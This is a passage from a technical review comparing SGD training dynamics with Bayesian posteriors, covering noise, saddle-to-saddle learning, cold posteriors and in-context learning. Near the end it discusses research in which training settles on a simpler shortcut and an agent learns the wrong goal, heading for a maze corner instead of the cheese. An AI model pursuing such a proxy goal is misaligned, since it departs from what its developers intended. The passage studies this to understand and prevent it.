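Langevin dynamics follows the gradient of the log posterior and adds random noise of the same strength in every direction and at every point. With small enough steps and unlimited time, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. SGD noise comes from the choice of batch, so it depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ at the current weights.

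Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derived this noise exactly for networks that only multiply matrices. Such a network has to learn a target matrix, which splits into independent components called modes, each with a strength s. Let w be the strength the network has learned so far. In a two-layer network with noise-free answers, the variance that SGD adds to w per unit of time is

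8 × (learning rate / batch size) × w² (s − w)²

The noise is zero before the mode is learned, peaks when w is half of s, and returns to zero when w reaches s. For s = 1, the variance at w = 0.99 is about 0.16% of its peak. SGD therefore settles on a single value of w at the end of training, while Langevin noise would keep w fluctuating around that value. In the experiments, the final strength of the largest mode was sharply concentrated at its target under SGD and much more spread out under Langevin noise.

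If the answers contain noise of variance σ², the final distribution is roughly Gaussian. For two layers and s = 1, its variance is σ² times the learning rate divided by the batch size. A posterior based on n examples would have variance σ²/n. The two variances are equal when n is the batch size divided by the learning rate, which is 3,200 for batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. The final distribution of SGD is then as wide as a posterior based on 3,200 examples, however many examples SGD has used.

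These formulas assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target's modes, and that SGD behaves like a continuous process. Corlouer and colleagues found the same qualitative behaviour when the first two assumptions held only approximately. The continuous approximation is less accurate about timing. In one comparison, real SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulated continuous process took 30. In both cases the network learned the strongest modes first, as it does under gradient descent without noise.

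*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) describes how noise during training makes runs of a two-layer linear network diverge, even when they start from identical weights. At each saddle point, the runs spread apart along the directions in which the loss curves downwards, then draw closer once the curvature in those directions turns positive. The variation between runs is therefore largest during the transitions. It depends on the path taken in training, unlike the width of a posterior, which depends on the data.

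### What happens along a set of equally good weights

The difference in noise matters most where many settings have the same loss. In the earlier example with loss a²b², the best settings form a cross where either a or b is zero. As measured by λ, the crossing point is part of a large volume of good weights.

Suppose Langevin dynamics has reached one arm of the cross, at distance a from the crossing point and with b near zero. The noise makes b fluctuate over a range proportional to 1/a, so the range widens closer to the crossing. Averaging over these fluctuations gives a steady pull on a towards the crossing, with strength proportional to 1/a. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) establishes a similar effect for a much wider class of losses. The noise pulls the weights from less singular parts of the zero-loss set towards more singular ones, and the pull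 grows without limit as the weights approach them.

SGD behaves differently on the same cross. Once b is zero, the network always outputs zero, which is the right answer on every example. Every gradient is then zero, so SGD stops wherever it is on the arm. If the answers are noisy, b keeps fluctuating and a drifts slowly towards the crossing. A short calculation shows that the pull in this noisy case is proportional to a, so it weakens near the crossing instead of growing.

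Whether SGD favours the most degenerate solution can therefore depend on something as incidental as label noise. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Corlouer and Mace in which SGD gets stuck along degenerate directions where a Bayesian learner would not. They also cite studies in which the weights circulate around critical points and never reach a posterior-like equilibrium.

Other work they review finds that SGD noise has its own bias towards simplicity. In some networks it pulls weights towards zero, so that units vanish or duplicate each other. In deep linear networks, Wang and Jacot (2023) found that SGD noise cannot make the weights jump from a matrix of lower rank (the number of independent modes in use) to one of higher rank. Sampling a posterior requires moves in both directions, and Langevin noise can make the upward jump.

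Noise may also have little effect on which solution training reaches. Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks and transformers in a single pass through the data. Networks switched from high to low noise partway through converged to the same solution as those trained with low noise throughout. If this holds generally for single-pass training, random exploration of the posterior is a poor explanation of which solution a network reaches in that setting.

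### Starting weights, learning rate and weight decay

Some influences on training, such as the starting weights, have a Bayesian counterpart. Researchers usually draw these weights from a Gaussian, which can also serve as the prior. If a different initial scale changes what SGD finds, a Bayesian calculation with the matching prior may predict the change. But a posterior averages over the prior, while each training run starts at one point. Ersoy and Wiesner trained linear networks on the same loss surface from either random weights or a state with one learned feature, and only the networks that started with the learned feature got trapped.

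An ordinary posterior does not depend on the learning rate. But the learning rate affects the final spread in the linear networks above, and it was also associated with λ̂ in the ResNet18 networks of Lau and colleagues.

Weight decay looks like a Gaussian prior, but the prior it matches changes with the number of training examples n, which a true prior would not do. Weight decay adds (δ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss. The negative log posterior contains n times the average loss, so the matching prior has variance 1/(nδ). With δ = 0.0001, the variance is 1 for 10,000 examples but 0.01 for a million.

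This affects the crossover. Under a fixed prior, a difference in squared weights adds a constant to the log-odds, and enough data outweighs it. Under fixed weight decay, the difference grows in proportion to n, just as the gain in fit does. In the worked example the loss gap is 0.02. If the squared weights of the complex solution add up to 400 more than those of the simple one, weight decay of 0.0001 cancels the gap completely at every n. The complex solution would then never take over. (AdamW shrinks the weights separately from its rescaled gradient, so it does not correspond exactly to any Gaussian prior.)

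### Comparing SGD with posterior samples on images

Despite these differences, SGD and Bayesian sampling can produce very similar predictions. The best-known evidence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each different list of 100 answers as a different function. About 10³⁰ such functions fit the training data perfectly.

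They trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopping each run when the network first classified all the training images correctly. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Bayesian posterior over functions, using a Gaussian process that describes the predictions of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

| | SGD | Bayesian samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
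| Probability held by the 913 functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Similar correlations appeared with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews. Changing the batch size had a smaller effect, which a change in learning rate could offset.

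Mingard and colleagues conclude that the networks' preference for functions that generalise comes mainly from the way random weights map to functions, rather than from SGD.

The agreement is less surprising than the number of possible functions, about 10³⁰, makes it seem. Errors on different test images were nearly independent in these experiments, so the probability of a whole function is roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. If the same images are difficult for both SGD and the Gaussian process, their function probabilities will mostly agree.

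The experiment also compares networks by the labels they give, not by their weights, so two internal mechanisms that give the same labels count as one function. The infinitely wide network has no separate regions with different λ. Training stopped at the first perfect fit to a dataset of fixed size, so the results do not cover changes in the solution after that point.

### Predicting what SGD finds from a prior over functions

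In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied both the prior and the amount of data. Their networks learned functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, so the researchers could control the complexity of the target function.

They estimated the prior by randomly setting the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recording the resulting functions. They measured the complexity K of each function by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. With a small initial weight scale, the prior probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally probable. With a weight scale eight times larger, the simplest functions are still about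 10²⁵ times more probable than average, but this is not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. To predict the complexity of the function that training will find, they used

P(K after training) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

where the average covers the five most accurate functions of each complexity. The likelihood factor depends only on the data, and P(K) only on the network.

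This is another version of the trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose a simple function is wrong on 16 of the 128 inputs, and the correct one is 10 bits more complex. The prior favours the simple function by 6.9 nats, and each training example favours the correct one by 0.13 nats on average, so the two are equally probable after about 52 examples.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained networks from 1,000 random starts with a variant of SGD. The formula captured the main differences in complexity across three target functions, several training-set sizes and both weight scales. Averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference to the results.

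These experiments come closer to the crossover question than the image experiments because they vary the training set size, m. As m grew, SGD found functions closer in complexity to the target, as the formula predicts. Each result still comes from a separate network at its first perfect fit, so the experiments don't show one network changing solution during training. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain the main trend, and allow that SGD may introduce further biases, especially when it learns new features.

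### Cold posteriors

Comparisons with finite networks have been less favourable. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled the weights of image and text classifiers from a posterior raised to the power 1/T, where T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and averaged the sampled networks' predictions. At T = 1, the predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. The predictions improved when T was well below 1, which amounts to counting each example several times. Such a distribution is called a **cold posterior**.

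Later researchers have mostly attributed the effect to the assumed likelihood. Aitchison pointed out that benchmark datasets are often curated. If an image is included only when three annotators independently agree on its label, the probability of that label is the cube of what one annotator would give it. Each log-likelihood should then be multiplied by three, which is the same as setting T to one third for the likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled posteriors with a more accurate method and traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. Other researchers have suggested unsuitable priors as a cause.

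The cold-posterior experiments show which temperature gives the best predictions, but SGD does not necessarily sample at that temperature. They also show that a network's posterior depends on the temperature T, so it is not a fixed standard. To leading order, changing T replaces n with n/T in the log-odds. At T = 0.1, the crossover in the worked example would come at 912 examples instead of 9,118.

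### A tempered posterior with limited access

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose that SGD samples a distorted version of the posterior late in training. They compare its motion to diffusion through a porous material, where a particle can only reach connected pores. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows as the square root of time. In their model it grows as

distance ∝ t^(dₛ/2λ)

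where dₛ, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the states it can reach.

In their model, the long-run distribution around a solution is proportional to exp(−loss/D), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Here D is the strength of the diffusion, which depends on λ, dₛ and a chosen length scale ξ:

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

Raising this distribution to a suitable power and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior, so SGD's effective temperature varies with the local geometry.

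As training continued, the distance that the weights of several trained networks moved fitted a power law well, with R² of at least 0.98. The exponent was 0.33 for a language model with a million parameters and 0.004 for ResNet18, so ten times as many steps would increase ResNet18's distance by only about 1%.

This confirms that the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, but it does not test the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtain dₛ by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so the relation holds automatically. Their check that dₛ is no larger than λ is equivalent to checking that the exponent is at most one half.

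To compare SGD with the posterior directly, they trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They approximated the posterior with Langevin dynamics and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After the correction, the two distributions were almost identical. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 0.009.

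That agreement depends on ξ, which they chose by comparing how well different values fitted. They describe diffusion as faster where λ is low, but the formula makes it slower there for any ξ below 1, including the 0.5 they used. The derivation also assumes large batches, an approximate steady state and a neighbourhood in which λ hardly varies. A transition between solutions violates the last two assumptions.

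### Effective temperature and local posteriors

An effective temperature is the simplest way to reconcile SGD with the Bayesian account. It moves the crossover but preserves the order of the solutions. But the size of the correction is a problem. For Carroll and colleagues' network with 128 tasks, even a generous estimate put the crossover at 190,000 sequences, while the network turned away from ridge after 15 million, so the temperature would have to be about 80 or more. Cold posteriors, by contrast, have temperatures below 1. The temperature is just a constant fitted to the observed timing unless it can be predicted in advance from the learning rate, the batch size or another measurable property.

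Another response is to restrict the posterior to weights near the current ones, as the estimator of λ already does with its spring-like penalty. A local posterior excludes solutions that training cannot reach, so it is compatible with networks that stay at ridge or never form a hexagon. But researchers have to choose the size of the neighbourhood. A posterior restricted to the current solution cannot predict a transition, and the problem of barriers returns if the neighbourhood also includes the next solution.

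Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that training follows some other principle with a similar trade-off between loss and complexity. Finding such a principle requires a case where both the training path and the Bayesian quantities are known.

### The "opposing staircases" problem

Levine proposes deep linear networks as that case. In September 2026 he listed the task as an open problem, named after the pattern Chen and colleagues saw in their autoencoders. In a two-layer network that starts from small, balanced weights, the learned strength of each mode follows

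dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

in suitable units of time. Each mode stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. The loss falls in steps, and between them the network sits near a saddle point where it has learned only the strongest modes. The problem is to define a version of λ at these saddles, calculate it, and prove or refute that it rises at every step as the loss falls.

λ is defined only at a local minimum, so saddles require a new definition. Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and taking the exponent with which that volume shrinks as ε shrinks.

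This candidate has a problem even in the smallest example, a network with one weight in each layer and loss ½(s − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value there by about s·ab, so the volume shrinks as ε log(1/ε) and the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is ½, so it falls when the network learns the mode. In larger networks, the weights with the same loss as the saddle form a surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space. A thin layer around that surface has a volume at least proportional to ε, so the exponent at a saddle cannot exceed 1 or reproduce a staircase that climbs through values such as 4, 6 and 8. This rules out one candidate, but the main problem remains open. Levine also suggests running the existing estimator of λ along a simulated staircase as a first check.

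Deep linear networks also show that training and the posterior can agree on the order in which modes are learned but not on the timing. Suppose the answers have noise of variance 1 and each mode adds 5 to λ. Learning a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2, so the free energy formula gives a crossover for that mode at n / log n = 10/s². The table compares this crossover with the time gradient descent takes to learn half of the mode, starting from w = 0.001.

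| Strength of the mode, s | Training time to learn half of it | Crossover sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 215 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 1,124 |

Gradient training and Bayesian inference both pick up the strongest mode first. Halving a mode's strength nearly doubles the training time but multiplies the crossover sample size by five or six. The training equation contains no complexity penalty, so the order in which a network learns its solutions is not enough to show that such a penalty is at work.

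## Explanations from learning speed instead of complexity penalties

Gradient descent can move from simple to complex solutions without any penalty on complexity. If a network learns some parts of a task faster than others, for a while it has learned only those parts, and a function built from fewer parts is usually simpler. This explanation is the main alternative to the Bayesian account. Two-layer linear networks are the clearest example, because an exact formula describes their whole course of training.

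### The staircase in a two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this formula. With uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned starting weights, each component (or mode) of strength s depends on one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second. Its loss is ½(s − ab)², so gradient descent with very small steps gives

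da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's speed is proportional to the size of the other, so two small weights grow slowly at first and then faster and faster. If they start equal, their product w = ab follows the equation from the previous section, dw/dt = 2w(s − w). Starting from w₀, it reaches half its final size after

t ≈ (1/2s) ln(s/w₀)

With w₀ = 0.001, this takes 1.04 units of time for a component of strength 4 and 3.45 for one of strength 1. When the target contains both, the loss falls in two steps.

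| Time | Learned strength of the s = 4 component | Learned strength of the s = 1 component | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The network learns the weaker component later only because that component's learning signal is weaker. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when they started from small random weights and when they used a network with a nonlinear step, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

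### How training moves between saddle points

The flat stretch around a loss of 0.5 comes from a saddle point, where the network has learned the strong component and both weights of the weak one, a and b, are zero. The slope there is zero, but the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs.

Training passes close to this point because the strong component is almost fully learned before the weak one has grown much. At time 1.5, the weak component has reached only 2% of its strength. Its weights then grow exponentially until they visibly affect the loss, and the network moves on to the next saddle or to the minimum. This sequence is called **saddle-to-saddle dynamics**. A downhill path leads away from every saddle, so the network doesn't need noise to cross a barrier.

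A similar mechanism operates in attention layers. In the Markov-chain task of Gibson and colleagues, transformers spend a long time predicting from state frequencies before they use transitions. In their theory, this change happens as two attention strengths grow from near zero. Small statistical regularities in the sequences push both strengths in the right direction. For example, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to match the state two steps earlier. When the researchers removed this regularity by resampling one state, the affected strength grew as t² instead of t, as the theory predicted.

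### What "simple" means in other architectures

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this explanation to fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). This means low rank in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network.

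They prove two general results, which also apply to deep networks:

- **Narrow solutions reappear in wide networks.** Take a narrow network at a point where the slope is zero, copy one of its units and split the outgoing weight between the original and the copy. The wider network computes the same function and also has zero slope. Under mild conditions, the new point is a saddle.
- **Wide networks can stay effectively narrow.** Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. For many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero.

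Together these results show that paths exist from simple saddles to more complex ones, but not that training from random weights follows such a path. Zhang and colleagues prove that training starts out along such a path in certain two-layer networks with small starting weights, and they give heuristic arguments for the later steps.

The reason differs between architectures. In linear networks, the data makes some directions grow faster than others, as in the calculation above. In linear self-attention, the units separate because small differences in their starting weights widen during training. For example, if two units follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.083 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% difference has become a twelvefold one.

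Simulations confirmed predictions based on this distinction. Adding units hardly changed the loss curves of linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because having more random starting values leaves smaller gaps between those values. When all components had equal strength, linear networks had only the first plateau, while linear self-attention kept its plateaus, though they were shorter.

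The theory doesn't cover every network. Two-layer tanh networks begin training the same way as linear ones, but their early weights don't keep them effectively narrow, so they probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. For deep networks, the evidence about training consists of simulations and a conjecture.

### A race between copying and memorising

Learning speed could also explain why in-context learning appears and later fades. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 labelled random vectors, followed by one of the same vectors without its label. All vectors came from a fixed list of K. The network could find the missing label by copying it from the sequence or by memorising the labels of the whole list.

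In their simplified model, attention does the copying, the feedforward layers do the memorising, and the two outputs are added together. The circuits still compete because they learn from the same errors. Copying develops at a speed proportional to the average probability that the memorising circuit gives to the wrong label. That probability starts at one half and falls to zero as the circuit memorises the list. If memorising finishes first, no error remains to train the copying circuit. A longer list takes longer to memorise, so copying wins when K is above some threshold.

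The model predicts how this threshold depends on the sequence length N. The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N. In separate experiments on feedforward networks, the total error signal available before memorising finished grew as K^0.7. The threshold should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43, and the measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41. The feedforward networks could memorise lists on both sides of the threshold, so a lack of capacity does not explain it.

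In Nguyen and Reddy's account, learning speed explains why in-context learning appears but does not by itself explain why it fades. Once copying works, little error remains and memorising slows sharply, but it continues. In the model, copying then fades only if weight decay, a penalty on weight size, shrinks the attention weights after the memorised labels have made them redundant. To reproduce fading in the transformer, Nguyen and Reddy had to regularise attention more heavily than the feedforward layers.

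### Choosing the predictor with the lower loss

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the network as a gate between two predictors. The in-weight predictor looks up what it has stored about an input, and it improves with more examples of that input. The in-context predictor copies labels from the sequence, so misleading labels there limit it. The paper shows that common gradient-based updates move the gate towards the predictor with the lower total loss so far.

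This is closer to Bayesian model selection than to a race. With C classes and N examples of the same input, the in-weight predictor's average excess loss is about

((C − 1)/2) × log N / N

Multiplying by N gives a total of ((C − 1)/2) log N, which is the Bayesian penalty for C − 1 free parameters. A gate that compares running totals of loss therefore makes the same comparison as a Bayes factor. If there are ten classes and the in-context predictor's loss is 0.05 nats per example higher than that of the best in-weight predictor, the in-weight predictor catches up after about 570 examples of that input.

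In the main experiment, two-layer transformers classified noisy vectors from five common and five rare classes, with one labelled example as context. Chan and colleagues varied the dataset from 64 to about a million examples but trained every model for 50,000 steps. In-context learning faded as the dataset grew, and it faded at smaller dataset sizes for the common classes than for the rare ones. When they doubled the input noise, which makes in-weight learning harder, in-context learning did not fade at any dataset size.

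### Strategies that share a layer

Nguyen and Reddy's model treats the competing circuits as independent, but Singh and colleagues found that these circuits can share parts. They studied two-layer transformers that moved from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy, which uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the context.

To locate the change, they combined layers from different points in training. When they used the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from any checkpoint after the initial plateau, the network behaved almost as it originally had at that checkpoint. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing. So the second layer serves both strategies, and the switch happens in the first layer, where attention moves from the preceding token to the current one.

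Sharing also helps in-context learning to appear. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had already moved to the hybrid strategy. However, in-context learning never appeared in networks that had fully learned the hybrid strategy first. The hybrid strategy therefore has to develop far enough to provide a useful second layer, but slowly enough for in-context learning to dominate for a while.

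Singh and colleagues reproduced these dynamics with a small mathematical model in which the faster strategy fades only if the slower one can reach a lower loss. They therefore made in-context learning more accurate by using the same image in the context and the query, and it persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. Since this intervention works by removing the loss gap, a Bayesian account in which in-context learning is the simpler solution predicts the same result.

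### Where speed and complexity predict the same order

In linear networks, the two accounts are hard to tell apart because each new component generally raises λ as well as lowering the loss. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites a result that λ in these networks is half the local codimension, meaning half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the surface of equally good settings. For a two-layer network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, this gives a λ of 37.5 for a target with no components, 40 for one, 42 for two and 44 for three. (These are values at minima. How to define λ at the saddles is the open "opposing staircases" problem.)

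Both accounts therefore predict that solutions appear in the same order during training. They are compatible if learning speed determines the path of training and the posterior determines which solution is preferable at a given sample size, but they conflict when both are offered as the reason for that order. Several changes to an experiment would distinguish between them.

| Change | Prediction from learning speed | Prediction from the posterior |
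|---|---|---|
| Halve a component's strength at equal complexity | Training takes about twice as long | Crossover needs five or six times as many examples |
| Start from smaller weights | Delay grows logarithmically | No change unless the prior changes too |
| Add data but keep the number of steps | No change if the learning signals stay the same | A more complex solution can take over |
| Change the optimiser or slow one circuit | The order can change | No change |

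### Changing signal strength and starting weights

The linear calculation confirms the speed prediction for signal strength, but it measures time in training steps, whereas the posterior depends on the number of examples. A flexible enough conversion from steps to examples could hide the disagreement. To do so for the three signal strengths tabulated in the previous section, the effective sample size would have to grow roughly as the cube of training time. But Wurgaft and colleagues' fits to transformers imply that evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps.

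Components of equal strength provide a better test of the two accounts. In linear networks, both accounts predict that these components are learned together, as they were. In linear self-attention, the loss still plateaued as the network learned them one at a time. Random differences in the starting weights explain this directly, but the posterior doesn't obviously explain it unless the components have different complexity penalties.

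Both accounts can predict that larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, as Zhang and colleagues found. A Bayesian calculation would do so if its prior had the same scale as the starting weights, but the size of the effect would differ. If a component has strength 1, the noise has variance 1 and each weight has a Gaussian prior of variance v, learning the component from n examples lowers the log prior by about 1/v nats and improves the fit by n/2 nats. The improvement outweighs the penalty once n exceeds about 2/v. Reducing v from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this threshold from about 2,000 examples to 20,000. In training, the same reduction in w₀ raises the time to learn half the component only from 3.5 to 4.6.

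The structure of the starting weights also affects how the loss falls. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights, the loss fell immediately and then went through plateaus, but when the starting rank matched the target's rank, it fell quickly without plateaus. The posterior for a given prior and dataset is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

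### Changing the speed of learning directly

Changing the optimiser can remove the staircase. Muon, which is used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other language models, rescales each update so that strong and weak components get equally large steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version called spectral gradient descent. In a two-layer linear network, both weights of every component grow at the same constant speed, so w grows as t² until it reaches s. In suitable units, a component of strength 1 is fully learned at time 1 and one of strength 4 at time 2. The weaker component finishes first, although the data, the network and the posterior are unchanged.

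The choice of optimiser can also affect which solution training reaches. In another experiment, a linear network had to translate seven input formats into seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. Networks trained with SGD found a shared low-rank solution that also worked for the other pairings. Those trained with spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairings equally well but mostly failed on the rest. A single posterior can't explain why the two optimisers reached different solutions.

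In a more targeted change, Gibson and colleagues scaled down the gradient for the attention to the previous state, which the general method needs, so that only this attention was learned more slowly. This did not change the network's outputs for any given weights, so it did not change the posterior either. Yet the number of chains needed for the general method to appear before memorising roughly doubled from its usual 94 or so. With 150 chains, for example, a network that would normally learn the general method first would memorise instead.

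They also sped up memorising by giving the later feedforward layer the identity of each chain. This raised the threshold about tenfold, but the test isolates the effect of learning speed less well because the extra information also changes which solutions are available and how complex they are.

These experiments show that learning speed can decide which solution comes first, but not that it always does. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, memorising replaced the general rule even though it had no head start.

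### Changing the amount of data at equal steps

Chan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to varying n while holding t fixed. Each network was trained on 1.6 million sequences, counting repeats. Each example came up about 25,000 times with the smallest dataset and only once or twice with the largest. Since in-context learning faded as the dataset grew, the number of training steps alone does not determine which strategy a network uses.

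Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by starting from complexity. Their theory compares the bits needed to describe a predictor with the bits it saves in describing the data, so more data should move networks from simple shortcuts to complex features. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks used features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

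Both results favour the view that the amount of data itself matters, but neither rules out learning speed, because a larger dataset also changes the gradients. With 64 examples, a network can memorise individual noisy vectors, while with a million it learns what the examples in each class have in common. A decisive test would vary the number of examples and also measure how fast each circuit learns when trained alone.

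## How the training data shifts the balance between solutions

The posterior odds between two solutions depend on which examples the training data contains, as well as how many. If the solutions do equally well on most examples, the loss gap between them comes entirely from the few where they differ. Making those examples more or less common can therefore change which solution the posterior favours.

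### Rare examples and the crossover

Suppose two solutions have the same loss on all examples except a fraction f, and on each of those the complex solution's loss is lower by δ. Averaged over the whole dataset, the loss gap is

Δℓ = fδ

With δ = 2, the complex solution assigns the right answer on these distinguishing examples about 7.4 times as much probability as the simple one does. If Δλ = 20 and f = 1%, the loss gap is 0.02 and the crossover comes at about 9,100 examples, as in the earlier worked example. If only 0.1% of examples distinguish the solutions, the crossover comes at about 117,000 examples, nearly thirteen times as many.

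| Fraction that distinguishes, f | Loss gap | Crossover sample size | Distinguishing examples by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 647 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 9,118 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 116,700 | 117 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 1,416,000 | 142 |

The last column changes much less than the others. Putting fδ into the crossover condition gives

nf = (Δλ/δ) log n

so the complex solution needs about 10 log n distinguishing examples, however many others surround them. That number creeps up because the complexity penalty grows with the whole dataset.

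Developers who can't collect more data can still change f, the fraction of examples that distinguish the two solutions. With 20,000 examples, the solutions are equally probable at f ≈ 0.5%, or 99 distinguishing examples. At 0.1% the simple solution leads by 158 nats, and at 1% the complex one leads by 202.

### Why training might settle on a shortcut

This calculation bears on AI alignment, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. They argue that training may settle on a simple shortcut instead of the behaviour its developers want. The less often the two differ on the training data, the longer the shortcut remains favoured. In their view, training may settle on a shortcut even when a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications single out one ideal behaviour. The ideal depends on many contingent rules, edge cases and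 moral distinctions, while a heuristic that complies on most inputs can be much simpler.

Only part of this argument is derived. The log-odds formula follows from Watanabe's theorem under its conditions, and if the lower-order terms cancel, rare distinguishing examples imply a late crossover. But the argument assumes that the misaligned solution has the lower λ, which is plausible but has not been measured. It also assumes that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this second assumption with the regression transformers that approached ridge before moving towards dMMSE.

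In that example, however, the simple solution was the one that worked on new tasks. So simplicity can favour the behaviour developers want, and which solution is simpler depends on the case. Alignment training also usually starts from a pretrained language model rather than random weights. Such a model may already represent much of what people value, in which case the intended behaviour might add little complexity.

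Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer the objection that trial and error has aligned models well enough without such a theory. They compare AI to the steam engine, which engineers first developed by tinkering. As pressures and temperatures rose, accidents followed, and engineers had to understand thermodynamics to keep the engines safe.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. They varied the fraction of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which are the only ones that distinguish the two goals.

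With standard training on a fixed mix of mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% or more of the mazes distinguished the goals. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests. When the rival goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the risk without reference to simplicity. If the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, a policy that fails on only a fraction f of mazes loses at most f on average. Training that stops within f of the best average return can therefore end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. They prove that this outcome is possible, but do not model why training would produce it rather than a policy with the right goal.

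The Bayesian account can explain why an agent learns the wrong goal if that goal is simpler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* estimates λ for a similar task without inner walls. Across 25 runs, λ̂ averaged 126 while the agent headed for the corner region and 329 once it went straight to the cheese, so the intended goal was more complex, as the explanation requires. The mix of episodes also affected which policies appeared. When the cheese was always in the corner, the agent never learned to seek it elsewhere. With enough randomly placed cheese and little discounting of later rewards, the agent skipped the corner-seeking stage.

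The effect of longer training fits the formula less well. Ten times as many examples should cut the required fraction about eightfold, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for substantially longer made the mouse only slightly more robust in the dish task. The formula could still hold if the effective sample size grows much more slowly than the number of training steps.

The proposed remedy raises f during training. An adversary finds mazes where the agent's return falls furthest below the best achievable return and makes them more common. In the corner task, every version of this method produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the original mazes distinguished the goals. But the method depends on estimating the best achievable return, and in the keys-and-chests task one version did worse than standard training because its estimates were poor.

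### Choosing between two equally accurate rules

When no training example distinguishes two solutions, f is zero and, to leading order, the solution with the smaller λ has the higher posterior probability. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which solution a network learns in this situation by changing the data to make one solution more complex.

Their transformers classified strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. Two rules fit all the training data:

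- **Nested** accepts a string only if every bracket closes properly, as in "(())".
- **Equal-Count** accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, including "))((".

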